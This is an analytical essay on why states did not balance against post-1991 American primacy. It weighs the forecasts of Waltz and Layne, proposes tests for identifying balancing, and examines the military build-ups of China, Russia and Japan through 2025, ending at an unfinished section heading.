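# Why the predicted balancing against American primacy never fully came, and whether a state leading in AI would be spared it

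## What is balancing, and how can it be recognised?

In international relations, balancing is what states do to counter another state strong enough to dominate them, by building up their own armed forces, forming alliances, or both. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and left the United States without an equal, the American political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Christopher Layne predicted that other major states would soon rise as counterweights. No military coalition against the United States formed. Scholars still disagree about why, and about whether the weapons programmes and diplomacy of China, Russia and several European states count as balancing. It is now also an open question whether a state whose artificial intelligence (AI) was clearly more capable than any rival's would provoke the resistance that the United States mostly escaped.

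Much of the disagreement is about what the word "balancing" covers. Some scholars count a Russian arms sale, or French opposition to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as balancing, while others consider these commerce and ordinary diplomacy.

### Anarchy and polarity

Theories of balancing start from anarchy, which in this field means only that no government stands above states. *Grand strategy* (McCallion 2024), an explainer for a think tank that wants the United States to do less abroad, gives the standard reasoning. States want to survive and stay independent, but none can be sure what the others intend, and no world police force will come if one is attacked. Each therefore needs enough military power to protect itself, alone or with allies. This reasoning underlies Waltz's structural realism, the theory that anarchy and the distribution of power push states towards similar behaviour, including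 balancing, whatever their ideologies. European history seemed to support the theory. The Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon, and Germany under Wilhelm II and then Hitler all tried to dominate the continent, and opposing coalitions eventually defeated each of them.

Polarity, the number of great powers in the system, is shorthand for the distribution of power. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) defines a pole as a state that holds an especially large share of the resources states use to get their way and that also excels in every component of capability. By convention, the components are population and territory, natural resources, economy, military strength and the competence of institutions. Neither a rich country with a modest army nor a poor one with a large army qualifies. Scholars largely agree that the world had four or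 more poles before 1945 (multipolarity), two by about 1950 (bipolarity) and one, called the unipole, by the 1990s (unipolarity).

Unipolarity in this sense describes resources, not how much influence they bring, so a unipole can fail to get its way. Christopher Layne, returning to his forecast in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), pointed to the insurgency in Iraq and the nuclear programmes of North Korea and Iran, none of which American power had stopped. Ikenberry and colleagues distinguish unipolarity from hegemony and empire, which refer to political control. Other writers use the terms more loosely, and Layne calls the United States a hegemon throughout.

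The United States was already the strongest state in the world when its only rival, the Soviet Union, collapsed in 1991, and no third state had the capabilities to fill the gap. During the 1990s, slow growth in Japan and Western Europe and high American military spending widened the lead further. Stephen Walt, in *Keeping the World "Off-Balance"*, called it a preponderance "unseen since the Roman Empire". In 2006 the United States produced 27.5 percent of world output at market exchange rates, or 22.5 percent after adjusting for price differences between countries. Japan, the next largest economy, produced 9.1 percent. The United States also accounted for 46 percent of the world's military spending, compared with about 5 percent each for Britain and France, the next largest spenders, and 4 percent for China. American military spending took about 4 percent of the country's GDP, down from an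 average of nearly 10 percent between 1950 and 1970.

America's economic lead has since shrunk much more than its military lead. The American share of world output fell from 20 to 15 percent between the start of the century and the early 2020s, while China's rose from 8 to 19, according to price-adjusted figures that McCallion takes from the International Monetary Fund. The American share of world military spending stayed at around 40 percent.

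### The varieties of balancing

Hard balancing, the traditional kind, means countering a stronger state with military build-ups or military alliances. A build-up is internal balancing. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union could field more troops in Europe, so the United States invested in technology, above all nuclear weapons, to offset the numbers. When the Soviet Union approached nuclear parity in the 1970s, the United States sought an advantage in quality.

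An alliance is external balancing, and the coalitions against Napoleon are the usual example. Britain and Russia competed for influence in the Baltic, in the Near East and on India's north-west frontier, but still allied against France. Polarity affects whether states rely more on alliances or on building up their own strength. The Cold War superpowers relied mainly on their own build-ups, because no third state was large enough to change the balance between them. Against a unipole, a state acting alone has little hope of catching up soon, so it needs partners, and they must all agree to take the risk together.

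Soft balancing uses diplomacy, institutions and law, without military force, to restrain a stronger state. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, names international institutions, economic statecraft and diplomatic arrangements as its tools. T. V. Paul gives an example in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005). In 1999 Russia and China kept the United Nations from approving NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia over Kosovo. NATO bombed anyway, and Russia then suspended its cooperation agreements with the alliance and withdrew its military mission from Brussels. Scholars dispute whether such manoeuvres count as balancing.

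Layne adds another category, leash-slipping, in which a state builds military capability to gain independence from a dominant state, even though it does not expect that state to attack it. His earliest case is Britain between 1945 and 1948, when Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, hoped to combine Britain, Western Europe and the Commonwealth into a "third force" that could equal the United States and the Soviet Union.

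States also have alternatives to balancing. Bandwagoning means aligning with the stronger or more threatening state. Walt treats it as giving in to a threat. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, thinks that definition far too narrow, because states often join the stronger side for what they can get out of it and need not feel threatened at all. Western Europe just after the Second World War fits his version. On Layne's account, its governing elites worried more about communist parties at home than about the Soviet Union, and they aligned with the United States because American economic aid helped to keep them in office. (A historian who thought that they chiefly feared the Soviet Union would call the same alignment balancing.)

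Buck-passing means leaving the burden of balancing to other states. Britain, protected by the English Channel, could often wait while the continental powers checked one another, and commit itself only when they seemed likely to fail. It eventually joined the coalitions against Napoleon and Germany, so buck-passing can delay balancing without preventing it.

### Balancing as behaviour, balance as outcome

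Balancing is something a state does, while a balance is a condition of the whole system in which no state stands far above the others. Layne insists on the difference because states can balance without producing a balance. Britain tried to with Bevin's third force, for example, but lacked the resources and failed. So the survival of unipolarity after 1991 does not by itself show that nobody resisted it.

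The distribution of power can also shift without balancing. A large, poor country that grows rich for its own reasons will shift it even if its government never considers the unipole.

The distinction is sound, but it can also protect a theory from contrary evidence. Waltz sometimes argued that his theory explains why balances form and does not necessarily predict what strategy any state will choose. Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, reply that such a theory is extremely hard to test and impossible to apply to a particular case. They add that Waltz had, in any case, said he expected states to balance against the United States. Layne's use of the distinction raises another problem. If a failed or feeble effort still counts as balancing, it can be identified only by showing what the government intended.

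### Power or threat?

In Waltz's theory states balance against power. Walt's balance-of-threat theory, which he developed in the 1980s, makes them balance against the most threatening state, which need not be the strongest. He breaks threat into four components:

- aggregate power: a state's population, economic and military capabilities, and technology;
- proximity: how near it is, since states find it harder to project power over long distances;
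- offensive capability: how far its forces are suited to attacking others;
- perceived intentions: how aggressive other governments believe it to be.

Proximity helps to explain why NATO's eastern members fear Russia more than its western members do, although all face the same Russian army. Walt also uses the theory to explain why the coalitions that won the two world wars grew much larger than they needed to match their opponents. Their size is odd if states only want to even out the distribution of power, but makes sense if they were joining against the side that frightened them.

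The two theories predict different responses to the United States after 1991. The country had more aggregate power than any other state, and its forces could strike almost anywhere. But it lay an ocean away from the other major powers, and few of them thought it meant to conquer them. If states balance against power, they should have balanced against the United States more or less regardless of how it behaved, whereas if they balance against threat, they might not have done so as long as its intentions seemed tolerable.

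Layne doubts that the theories separate so neatly. He notes that three of Walt's four components of threat rise and fall with military power. Every bid for mastery of Europe since 1648 met a balancing coalition, but the states that made those bids were both strong and menacing, so these cases do not reveal which quality provoked the response. Layne also argues that the distinction nearly vanishes under unipolarity, because misjudging the intentions of a state with no counterweight could be ruinous, which makes its capabilities the threat. His criticism of Walt's historical evidence is strong. His claim about unipolarity is weaker, because it mainly concerns what prudent governments ought to fear, and he concedes that there has been little hard balancing against the United States.

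### Motive, and three tests

Both theories concern why states act, and motives are hard to observe. A new missile looks much the same whether a government bought it to hold off the United States, frighten a neighbour, impress voters or keep a factory open. Brooks and Wohlforth complain that writers on soft balancing ignored this problem and counted almost anything inconvenient to Washington as balancing. They offer four other explanations for such behaviour: economic interest, regional security, sincere disagreement over a particular policy (and the bargaining that goes with it), and domestic politics.

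Russia's arms sales to China and India in the years after the Cold War show how much difference it makes whether balancing is judged by effect or by motive. The Russian armed forces could not use most of what Russia's defence industry produced, so the weapons sold to China and India added to total military strength outside the United States. The sales look like balancing if judged by that effect, but Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that Russia made them because its collapsing arms industry needed customers. Russia also tended to sell India more advanced systems than it sold China, and many Russian analysts saw the partnership with India as insurance against Chinese power, which is a regional motive.

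Even in Paul's Kosovo example, Russia had mixed motives. It objected to American unilateralism, but it also feared a precedent for Chechnya, where it faced its own separatists, and President Boris Yeltsin was concerned about his standing at home.

Leaders' statements are little help in recognising balancing. A government that is balancing may keep quiet about it, while one that is not may talk of a "multipolar world" to please its voters, to get more in return for cooperating with Washington, or to give its neighbours something they can all agree on. Conciliatory statements can be misread too. Layne takes China's slogan of a "peaceful rise" as strong evidence that its leaders feared an American attack before they had grown strong enough to resist one. That may be true, but if both belligerent and conciliatory speeches count as signs of balancing, speeches cannot show whether a state is balancing.

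Brooks and Wohlforth propose stricter conditions. An act is soft balancing only if the state would not have taken it had the United States been less powerful, and only if the state could reasonably expect it to reduce the American ability to threaten others. Those conditions extend readily to hard balancing, and they yield three tests for any measure:

1. Whom is it aimed at? The range of a weapon, the place where it is deployed and the war that its owners train for are better evidence than speeches.
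2. Does it reduce the leader's advantage? A state that raises its military budget while the leader raises its own by more has not narrowed the gap. A diplomatic defeat may embarrass the leader and leave its forces exactly as they were.
3. Would the state have taken it anyway? If a hostile neighbour, a struggling industry or an election would have been reason enough, the leader's power explains little. What a government gives up is informative here. Russia and China signed a treaty of friendship in 2001, for example, but neither accepted any large cost in its relations with Washington for the sake of the other.

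The American and Soviet build-ups of the Cold War easily pass all three tests. Russia's arms sales to China pass the test of effect, but they fail another because Russia would have made them anyway. China, as the buyer, must be judged separately, since it may have wanted the same weapons for a war against American forces. The diplomacy over Kosovo had a clear target but did not reduce American military power.

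Some cases are hard to classify. Britain decided to build an atomic bomb in the late 1940s, when the Soviet Union was the obvious danger. Years later Clement Attlee, who had been prime minister, explained the decision by talking about the United States: "We had to hold up our position vis-à-vis the Americans." The bomb made Britain somewhat less dependent on Washington. But Attlee's recollection is little more than suggestive evidence about whether Britain would have built it with only the Soviet Union to worry about.

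## What did Waltz and Layne predict, and why?

When the Soviet bloc broke up, most people who wrote about foreign policy expected a return to a world of several great powers. The American columnist Charles Krauthammer claimed in 1990 that a "unipolar moment" had begun instead. He recalled in *The Unipolar Moment Revisited* that critics saw this claim as wild optimism or American arrogance. Within three years the dispute had moved on to how long American primacy would last.

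Officials in Washington hoped American primacy would last a long time. In March 1992 the *New York Times* obtained a draft Pentagon planning document that called for "deterring potential competitors from even aspiring to a larger regional or global role". Its drafters had mainly Japan and Germany in mind, and planned to persuade both that they were better off under American protection than as great powers in their own right. Layne argued in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993) that no such plan could work.

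### The forecasts

Layne called unipolarity "a geopolitical interlude that will give way to multipolarity between 2000-2010". He expected Japan and Germany to lead this shift by acquiring the full range of great-power capabilities, including nuclear weapons. He also thought it very likely that Japan's national product would match or pass America's early in the twenty-first century. If it did, he expected intense rivalry between the two countries and possibly war.

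Some of the early signs he reported were substantial. Japan was importing plutonium in bulk and, by his account, planning a navy that had aircraft carriers and could operate without the American Seventh Fleet. Other signs were slight. German diplomats would now speak German at international conferences, which he counted as evidence of their country's ambition.

Waltz published his own forecast in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993). At that point he thought the world was still bipolar, in an altered form, because Russia could still look after its own defence and no new great power had appeared. But no state now held the United States in check, and he expected others, alone or together, to bring its power into balance. He thought Japan, China, and either Germany or a West European state might become great powers within "ten or twenty years" (by 2003 or 2013). He expected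 the United States to stay ahead of them economically and militarily for some years.

In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz accepted that the system had become unipolar. He still thought the movement to multipolarity was "all-but-inevitable", but he no longer gave a date.

### Uneven growth, imitation and balancing

Layne uses "eligible states" for those with the resources to become great powers if they choose. Because economies grow at different rates, he argues, some eligible state will sooner or later grow faster than the leader and narrow the gap. Drawing on the political scientist Robert Gilpin and the historian Paul Kennedy, he adds that growth changes what a state wants. A richer state can more easily challenge existing arrangements. It also acquires markets, suppliers and bases abroad, and then needs forces to defend them.

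States in competition also copy whatever has worked for their rivals, from weapons and tactics to tax collection, because those that fall behind may not survive. Layne calls this the "sameness effect". A state that has most of the capabilities of a great power but lacks a few is vulnerable to states that have them all. That is why he and Waltz both thought that a rich Japan could not remain without nuclear weapons.

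Power in a unipolar system is about as lopsided as it can be, so the pressure on eligible states to balance by building themselves up "should be overwhelming". The leader may exploit them if they don't. Once they have built themselves up, the leader's relative power falls and unipolarity ends.

Layne accepts that governments still have to decide to do all this, but he thinks they have little choice. Eligible states that fail to become great powers are, he writes, "predictably punished", as nineteenth-century China was. He thinks Italy after 1860 is far more typical. It was poor, financially weak and short of raw materials, but it still tried to be a great power.

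Layne thought that even a kindly leader would face balancing, because other states must judge a leader without a counterweight by its capabilities. He also thought kindness speeds up the leader's decline. Allies under American protection spend less on their armies and more on productive investment, and an open world economy gives them American technology. He doubted, too, that the kindness was reliable. In February 1992 Vice President Dan Quayle had linked the American commitment to NATO with European concessions in trade talks. Layne thought Japan was almost certain to notice that it was open to similar pressure, since it depended on Persian Gulf oil whose flow the United States could control.

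The argument is weakest at its starting point, that countries grow at different rates. This is close to a truism, but it doesn't show which country will grow faster. In the decade after the Cold War, uneven growth widened the American lead. Between 1990 and 1998 the American economy grew by 27 percent, the European Union's by 15 percent and Japan's by 9 percent, according to figures in Ikenberry's *America Unrivaled* (2002).

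Waltz had reason to know how unreliable such projections are. He admits in his 1993 article that when he looked through national growth rates in 1964 for possible future great powers, he did not consider Japan. He also cites there an extrapolation of growth rates from 1950 to 1980 that put output per head in 2010 at $31,000 in Japan and $19,000 in the United States.

### Were France and Britain unipoles?

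Layne drew on history as well as theory. He claimed that the world had been unipolar twice before, under France from 1660 and under Britain from 1860, and that new great powers had ended unipolarity both times.

France in 1660 had the largest population in Europe and the most efficient central government. Louis XIV's ministers created a professional standing army under civilian administration and rebuilt the finances to pay for it. Spain was in decline, England was recovering from civil strife, and Habsburg Austria could not mobilise its resources. England and Austria then organised the Grand Alliance, fought France in the Nine Years' War and the War of the Spanish Succession, and copied French methods of raising armies and money. Layne's argument requires both responses, opposing France and copying it. England fought France almost continuously for twenty-five years after 1688 and ended with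 a much larger state and the strongest navy in the world. By 1713 Britain, Austria and Russia had joined France as great powers.

In 1860 Britain's navy was about as strong as the next three or four combined, and its industry per head was more than twice that of France, which came second. Layne examines three countries that rose while Britain was dominant. Germany fits his argument best. Its share of world manufacturing went from 4.9 percent in 1860 to 14.8 percent in 1913, and its leaders built a battle fleet because they feared that Britain could otherwise set the limits of German trade and independence. Layne concedes that it is unclear how far the rise of the United States was a response to British primacy. Japan hardly fits at all. Its share of world manufacturing rose only from 2.6 to 3.8 percent between 1860 and 1938, so uneven growth doesn't explain its rise, and Layne accepts that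 this rise was not a direct response to unipolarity. The Meiji reformers had watched Britain defeat China in the Opium Wars and were determined to prevent the same from happening to Japan.

More seriously, neither period looks unipolar. A unipole has to excel in every component of power, but Victorian Britain had a small army and, as Layne says, turned away from Europe's security affairs in the 1860s. He also names France and Russia, both great powers, as its chief adversaries in the 1880s, so Britain was not the only great power. Louis XIV's France had a weaker navy than the Dutch Republic in 1660, and Austria had to worry about the Ottoman Empire as well as France.

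Layne gives Britain 53.2 percent of world manufacturing in 1860, slightly more than he gives the United States in 1945, but only 22.9 percent in 1880. British industry did not collapse in those twenty years, so the two figures cannot both measure the same thing. On the 1880 figure, Britain led the United States by about eight percentage points, a solid lead but far short of the American position in the 1990s.

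Few other scholars accept these as unipolar periods. Waltz treats the more than three centuries before the Second World War as a single multipolar era in which a dozen great powers came and went. *American Ascendancy*, an essay in *The National Interest*, dates the last comparable concentration of power to the height of Rome.

England and Austria could resist France because they had each other, and Germany could challenge Britain in a Europe that already held several strong states. These cases are good evidence that states balance against the strongest of several great powers, which hardly anyone disputes, but much weaker evidence about how states act when there is only one.

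The two cases do not support Layne's dates either, which imply that American unipolarity would last only ten or twenty years. By his own reckoning, each period lasted about half a century, so if American unipolarity began in 1991 and followed the same course, it would end around 2040.

### Waltz's two reasons and his candidates

Waltz called unipolarity the least durable international structure because of how a state behaves when nobody can stop it and how others feel about living beside such a state. His argument did not depend on an earlier case of unipolarity.

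Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks beyond their borders. During the Cold War, the Soviet threat had kept American policy fairly constant. Without a threat, policy becomes "capricious" and follows domestic impulses. His main example was the enlargement of NATO, which he attributed partly to President Clinton's interest in voters of East European descent and partly to lobbying by arms manufacturers. The United States also kept 100,000 troops in East Asia and another 100,000 in Western Europe, where he could see no military threat. He thought that keeping the world as it was would exceed American resources "in the not very long run".

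Even if the leader showed restraint, weaker states would worry about what it might do later. Waltz suggests that Americans ought to understand this, since the founders of their republic distrusted unchecked power at home. The United States meant well, but it defined peace and justice to its own liking, and its interventions in Central America gave others little reason to count on its self-restraint.

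Overextension, unlike fear, does not depend on balancing. A leader that exhausts itself will lose its position even if every other state does nothing. Waltz could therefore be right that unipolarity is short-lived even if he was wrong about balancing, the reason his theory is famous for.

Waltz's list of candidates in 2000 resembled his earlier one, with some changes of emphasis. The European Union had the population, wealth, technology and forces of a great power, but it could act abroad only when its members agreed. He expected it to count for little "for as far ahead as the eye can see" unless an impatient Germany decided to lead a coalition. He thought Russia's rise was further off and saw the most change in Asia. China would become a great power "even without trying very hard" as long as it stayed united and competently governed, since growth of 7 to 9 percent a year doubles an economy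 in eight to ten years. Japan was closer to great-power status then, but China had the greater long-term potential.

Nuclear weapons made it easier to become a great power. A state that wants only to deter attack needs a force that can survive a first strike and retaliate, but it does not have to match its rival's arsenal. Waltz thought a country with less than half of the leader's economic capacity could compete militarily on those terms. Japan and Germany could thus become great powers whenever they chose, and he called choosing not to a "structural anomaly" that a state would find hard to sustain.

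So Waltz expected Japan to build nuclear weapons. It had the technology and the plutonium. A secret foreign ministry report of 1969 had recommended keeping the capacity to build a bomb whether or not Japan joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and successive governments had read the constitution as permitting purely defensive nuclear weapons. The memory of the Second World War held the country back, but he expected that inhibition to fade as the generations changed.

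Waltz expected Japan to arm because China was building up its forces, because North Korea might have the bomb, and because the Japanese could not be sure that the United States would defend them. None of these reasons is fear of American power, which is why Layne expected Japan to arm. In Waltz's account, Japan arms mainly against its neighbours, and a new balance of power in the world emerges as a by-product. A Japanese bomb would have borne out his forecast of multipolarity, but it would have been poor evidence that states balance against a unipole.

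### "Not today but tomorrow"

Waltz knew in 2000 that balancing was late, and he headed his defence "Not Today but Tomorrow." He argued that structural theory can predict that a balance will form but not when, because it deals with the pressures on states and not with their responses. He also thought the delay was easy to explain. Earlier great wars had left several great powers that could form a new balance, while the Cold War had left only one.

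A forecast can be sound without a date. Seismologists may be sure that a fault will slip without knowing in which decade, but they can measure the strain building up and say how often similar faults have slipped before. Waltz offers little evidence of that kind, and he qualifies his forecast heavily. He says that major states tend to balance "when they have to", and that a dominant power may suppress balancing, as the United States had done in Europe. Weak and divided states may be unable to combine, and governments are free to ignore the pressure to balance if they accept the consequences. Each qualification is sensible, but together they cover nearly every case in which balancing fails to happen.

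Waltz sums up his position this way: "Structures shape and shove; they do not determine the actions of states." He is discussing NATO, whose end many realists had wrongly predicted because, he says, they underestimated "America's folly". That explanation is reasonable, but if governments can resist structural pressures, his theory cannot also establish that the American effort to keep the world unipolar "is doomed", as he writes in the same article. The more modest claim, that structure only puts pressure on states, is easier to defend but predicts much less.

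Waltz approves of the political scientist Charles Kegley's suggestion that a return to multipolarity would vindicate realists. That is too easy a test of their theory, because China's economic growth could bring multipolarity without any balancing.

Some of what Waltz and Layne wrote can be put to a harder test. One example is the claim that unipolarity is the least durable structure. Bipolarity lasted about forty-five years, so the claim fails if unipolarity survives into the late 2030s, though there has been only one bipolar era to compare it with. The political scientist Michael Beckley expects unipolarity to last well past then. In a passage quoted in *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, from the International Security Studies Forum, he writes that the United States will remain the only superpower for decades and probably throughout this century.

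Layne also held that eligible states which choose not to become great powers are punished, and Waltz that states which disregard the imperatives of power must expect to suffer for it. Japan and Germany have made that choice for more than three decades. They have complained about American trade policy and about being dragged into American quarrels, but nobody has invaded or dismembered them, and both have remained rich. A defender of the theory can answer that American protection spared them, and perhaps it did. But then sheltering behind the strongest state is a workable alternative to balancing against it, which Layne denied in 1993. I think this is stronger evidence against the theory than the missing coalition, because a defender cannot explain it away by saying that balancing will come later.

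### What Layne conceded

In a footnote to his 2006 article, Layne wrote of the two forecasts, "Obviously, these predictions were wrong." He added that he still believed the analysis behind them was correct, and that China's rise might gradually be fulfilling it.

Layne gives three reasons for the error. He and Waltz had not seen that American power gives other major states reasons to align with the United States as well as to balance against it. They had overlooked internal problems that kept Russia, China, Germany and Japan from acting as counterweights. They had also not understood that it is harder to balance against a state that already dominates than to stop one that is still rising.

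These are good reasons, but they weaken his 1993 argument more than he admits. He had treated the pressure to become a great power as overwhelming. If an equally natural pressure pushes states to side with the leader, his analysis left out half of the forces at work, and no one could have used it to predict which half would prevail. His point that established leaders are hard to balance against is also hard to reconcile with his historical cases. He had presented France in 1660 and Britain in 1860 as already dominant, and had argued that other states ended their dominance within about fifty years. Either balancing against an established leader is not so hard or, as seems much more likely, France and Britain were never in the position that the United States reached in 1991.

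Waltz was right about China, which he named in both articles as a candidate to become a great power. Layne deserves less credit. In 1993 he treated China mostly as a country that the United States might find useful in a multipolar world and should therefore avoid offending. He feared a challenge from Japan, and compared the rivalry he expected between Japan and the United States to that between Germany and Britain before 1914.

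Layne later applied the same comparison to China. In *The Shadow of the Past*, written as the centenary of the First World War approached, he argues that relations between China and the United States resemble the Anglo-German antagonism. In an earlier article, as summarized by the Rising Powers Initiative, a research project at George Washington University, he doubted China's promise of a "peaceful rise" because new great powers have usually brought upheaval. But he does not think war is inevitable, and he expects the outcome to depend more on Washington's choices than on Beijing's. In 1993, by contrast, he had blamed the structure of the international system for the conflict he imagined with Japan.

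## How far did other states arm or ally against the United States?

The dates Waltz and Layne gave have passed, and the military record since 1991 is long enough to judge most of their predictions. There was little sign of hard balancing in the 1990s. Russia could barely pay its soldiers, and Western European governments cut their armies once the Soviet threat was gone.

Lieber and Alexander (2005), in *Waiting for Balancing*, looked for balancing halfway through the decade in which Layne expected unipolarity to end. The invasion of Iraq had convinced some analysts that a backlash was under way, and a few thought they could already see hard balancing. Lieber and Alexander found "little credible evidence" of either hard or soft balancing. Paul, who did believe in soft balancing, agreed that China, France, Germany, India and Russia had mostly given up hard balancing.

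Lieber and Alexander argued that these states had no motive to compete because American strategy threatened only a few regimes and terrorist groups. Most governments either shared American aims in the war on terrorism or had no direct stake in it. Lieber and Alexander expected only those the United States was targeting to balance against it. Their argument leaves open what a major power would do if it came to see itself as a target.

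Little had changed by 2016, three years after the last of Waltz's dates. These figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026), which keeps a widely used record of military spending. Its figures for China and Russia are estimates.

| Country | Spending in 2025 ($ billion) | Share of GDP, 2016 (%) | Share of GDP, 2025 (%) | Real change, 2016–25 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
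| United States | 954 | 3.4 | 3.1 | +11 |
| China | 336 | 1.7 | 1.7 | +62 |
| Russia | 190 | 5.4 | 7.5 | +96 |
| Germany | 114 | 1.1 | 2.3 | +118 |
| United Kingdom | 89 | 2.0 | 2.4 | +32 |
| France | 68 | 1.9 | 2.0 | +21 |
| Japan | 62 | 0.9 | 1.4 | +61 |

In 2016, Germany and Japan each spent roughly a third as much of their national income on their forces as the United States did, which was too little to catch up with a richer rival. Among the major powers, only Russia spent a larger share than the United States, and its economy was much smaller.

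All of these countries have raised their spending since then. SIPRI's growth rates imply that the United States outspent China by about four to one in 2016. In 2025 the ratio was 2.8 to one. Part of the latest narrowing results from SIPRI's practice of counting financial military aid as spending by the donor. American spending fell by 7.5 percent in 2025, mainly because Washington gave much less of this aid. But figures converted at market exchange rates understate what China gets for its money, because soldiers and shipbuilding cost less in China.

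The record on alliances favours the United States even more. No two major powers have formed a mutual defence pact against it. NATO has grown from 16 members in 1991 to 32. Its members, together with Japan, South Korea and Australia, account for about 60 percent of the world's military spending, while China and Russia account for about 18 percent between them.

### Japan and Russia

Japan, the challenger that Layne feared most, still relies on its alliance with the United States for protection. It began a large build-up in 2022, and in 2025 its military spending was a larger share of GDP than in any year since 1958. SIPRI attributes this to Japanese worries about China and North Korea. Waltz predicted that motive, but he also expected Japan to acquire nuclear weapons, and it has not. Much of its equipment spending goes to cruise missiles and other long-range weapons that Japan would use alongside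 American forces in a war with China.

Russia is now arming on a scale that recalls the Cold War. It spends a fifth of its government budget on the military, the highest share SIPRI has recorded for the country. Most of this effort goes into the war in Ukraine. Russia has been buying cheap weapons in bulk, especially drones, partly to make up for the aircraft and armoured vehicles it has lost. These weapons help it against Ukraine and worry its other neighbours, but they do little to reduce American military power.

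Russia's newest nuclear weapons are a better candidate for balancing against the United States. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several of them, including a hypersonic glide vehicle and a nuclear-powered torpedo, as answers to American missile defences. They are clearly aimed at the United States, but their effect is smaller than the publicity suggested, because Russia could already retaliate against the United States and the new weapons mainly preserve that ability.

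### China's build-up

China is the strongest candidate for the balancer that Waltz and Layne expected. In 1996, after China had fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, the United States sent two aircraft-carrier groups to the area, and China had no good way to threaten them. China has spent much of the time since then making such a deployment dangerous, building ballistic missiles that can strike ships at sea, others that can reach the American bases on Guam, a large submarine force, and a navy with more ships than any other. The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese armed forces called the build-up "historic", as Noury (2025) reported in *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*.

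China's build-up is clearly aimed at the United States. Taiwan has no aircraft carriers and no bases on Guam, so missiles for attacking them make sense mainly against American forces. The build-up also serves a regional purpose, winning a war over Taiwan, but American forces are the main obstacle to that. *Our Prewar Era*, an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes many of China's new forces as what it would need to subdue Taiwan while deterring or defeating American intervention.

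China's balancing has also constrained the United States, at least in the western Pacific. According to *The End of the American Era*, a reply to a 2023 article in which Brooks and Wohlforth maintained that the world was still unipolar, American policymakers and experts routinely argue that China's growth has left the United States unable to meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time. A leader that has to choose between regions has lost some freedom of action. The reply also claims that any balancing, however weak, shows that unipolarity is over. This argument is less convincing, because a weak effort is little evidence of who is strong.

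In 2016 Brooks and Wohlforth argued that China would take much longer to match the United States than earlier challengers had taken to match the leading states of their day. They gave three reasons: China started from a much lower technological level than the leader, the military gap was far larger, and modern weapons had become so complex that states could no longer turn wealth quickly into military power. The technological gap has narrowed since. SIPRI records that in 2025 China tested prototypes of two advanced combat aircraft and brought a new strategic bomber, the H-20, into initial service. China is still far from being able to fight large wars on other continents, as the United States can, but it doesn't need that ability to keep American ships away from its coast.

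The last test asks whether China would have done all this anyway, and here the spending figures favour the sceptics. China's military budget has grown for 31 years in a row, longer than any other country's in SIPRI's records. But it took 1.7 percent of GDP in 2025, the same as its average over the previous nine years. A government that felt a growing threat would normally devote a growing share of its income to meeting it. China has instead spent a steady share of a fast-growing income, as a country with no particular quarrel with Washington might have done. (This may be changing. Spending rose by 7.4 percent in 2025, faster than the economy and by the most in a decade.)

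China's choice of weapons is evidence too, along with the size of its budget. Economic growth explains how China could afford more weapons, but not why it chose missiles that can hit a carrier far out in the Pacific. It would have had less use for them if it had worried only about India, Vietnam and its own borders. The budget also leans towards equipment. A defence consultancy has found that China now spends more on it each year than the United States does, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*.

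China's nuclear forces offer the clearest evidence of motive. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production. SIPRI's figure is 620, according to *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026). The similar figures are weak confirmation of each other, because Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda also wrote SIPRI's chapter on the subject. That chapter, *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), puts the world's military stockpiles at about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, so China holds roughly 6 percent of the total.

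China's nuclear arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. Many people in Washington see this as a rush to parity with the United States and a break with minimum deterrence, China's old policy of keeping only enough weapons to retaliate. But Zhang (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that the size and shape of the force have followed the leaders' judgement about their main adversary since the 1960s. In his account, they built the force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union and are now adapting it to the United States.

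Zhang's account makes the expansion look less like a bid for superiority and much more like balancing. If China's leaders expanded the force because they came to see the United States as their main adversary, then the expansion was directed at the United States and probably would not have happened otherwise. The account also fits Lieber and Alexander's expectation that states will balance when they feel targeted.

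### Late balancing or regional ambition?

Evidence since 2006 has strengthened Layne's later view that China's rise may be fulfilling his forecast. China has built up its own strength, aimed much of it at American forces, and made those forces less safe in a region they once dominated. A defender of the forecast could also argue that internal balancing takes decades when the leader starts so far ahead.

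The American political scientist John Mearsheimer is a strong advocate of the regional interpretation. In *Can China Rise Peacefully?* (2014), he argues that if China keeps growing, it will try to dominate Asia as the United States dominates the Americas, and to push American forces out as the United States pushed out the European powers in the nineteenth century. He points to Beijing's protests in 2010 against American naval exercises in the Yellow Sea, which the Obama administration then moved to the Sea of Japan. On this view, China is acting more to remove a competitor from its region than to resist a threat.

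The two interpretations overlap more than their supporters tend to admit. A state that wants to control its region has to counter the outside power that stands in its way, so it would build the same missiles as a state that wants only to protect itself. The interpretations differ over what would satisfy China. If China is balancing to protect itself, it should slow its buildup once it feels safe from American attack, whereas if it wants to dominate Asia, it should keep building after that point and its neighbours should become alarmed.

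Several of China's neighbours have armed or allied against it. Taiwan raised its military spending by 14 percent in 2025, the biggest rise since at least 1988, as Chinese drills around the island grew larger and more complex. Mearsheimer expected most of China's neighbours to join the United States against China, and Japan has done so. He was badly wrong about Russia, which he also expected to join.

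On balance, China's build-up counts as internal balancing against the United States in the western Pacific. Economic growth explains most of its size, while American power explains much of its design and probably most of the nuclear expansion. This is a substantial success for structural realism, but it involves only one state, and the build-up became formidable only after the dates by which balancing had been forecast.

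### What Russia and China have promised each other

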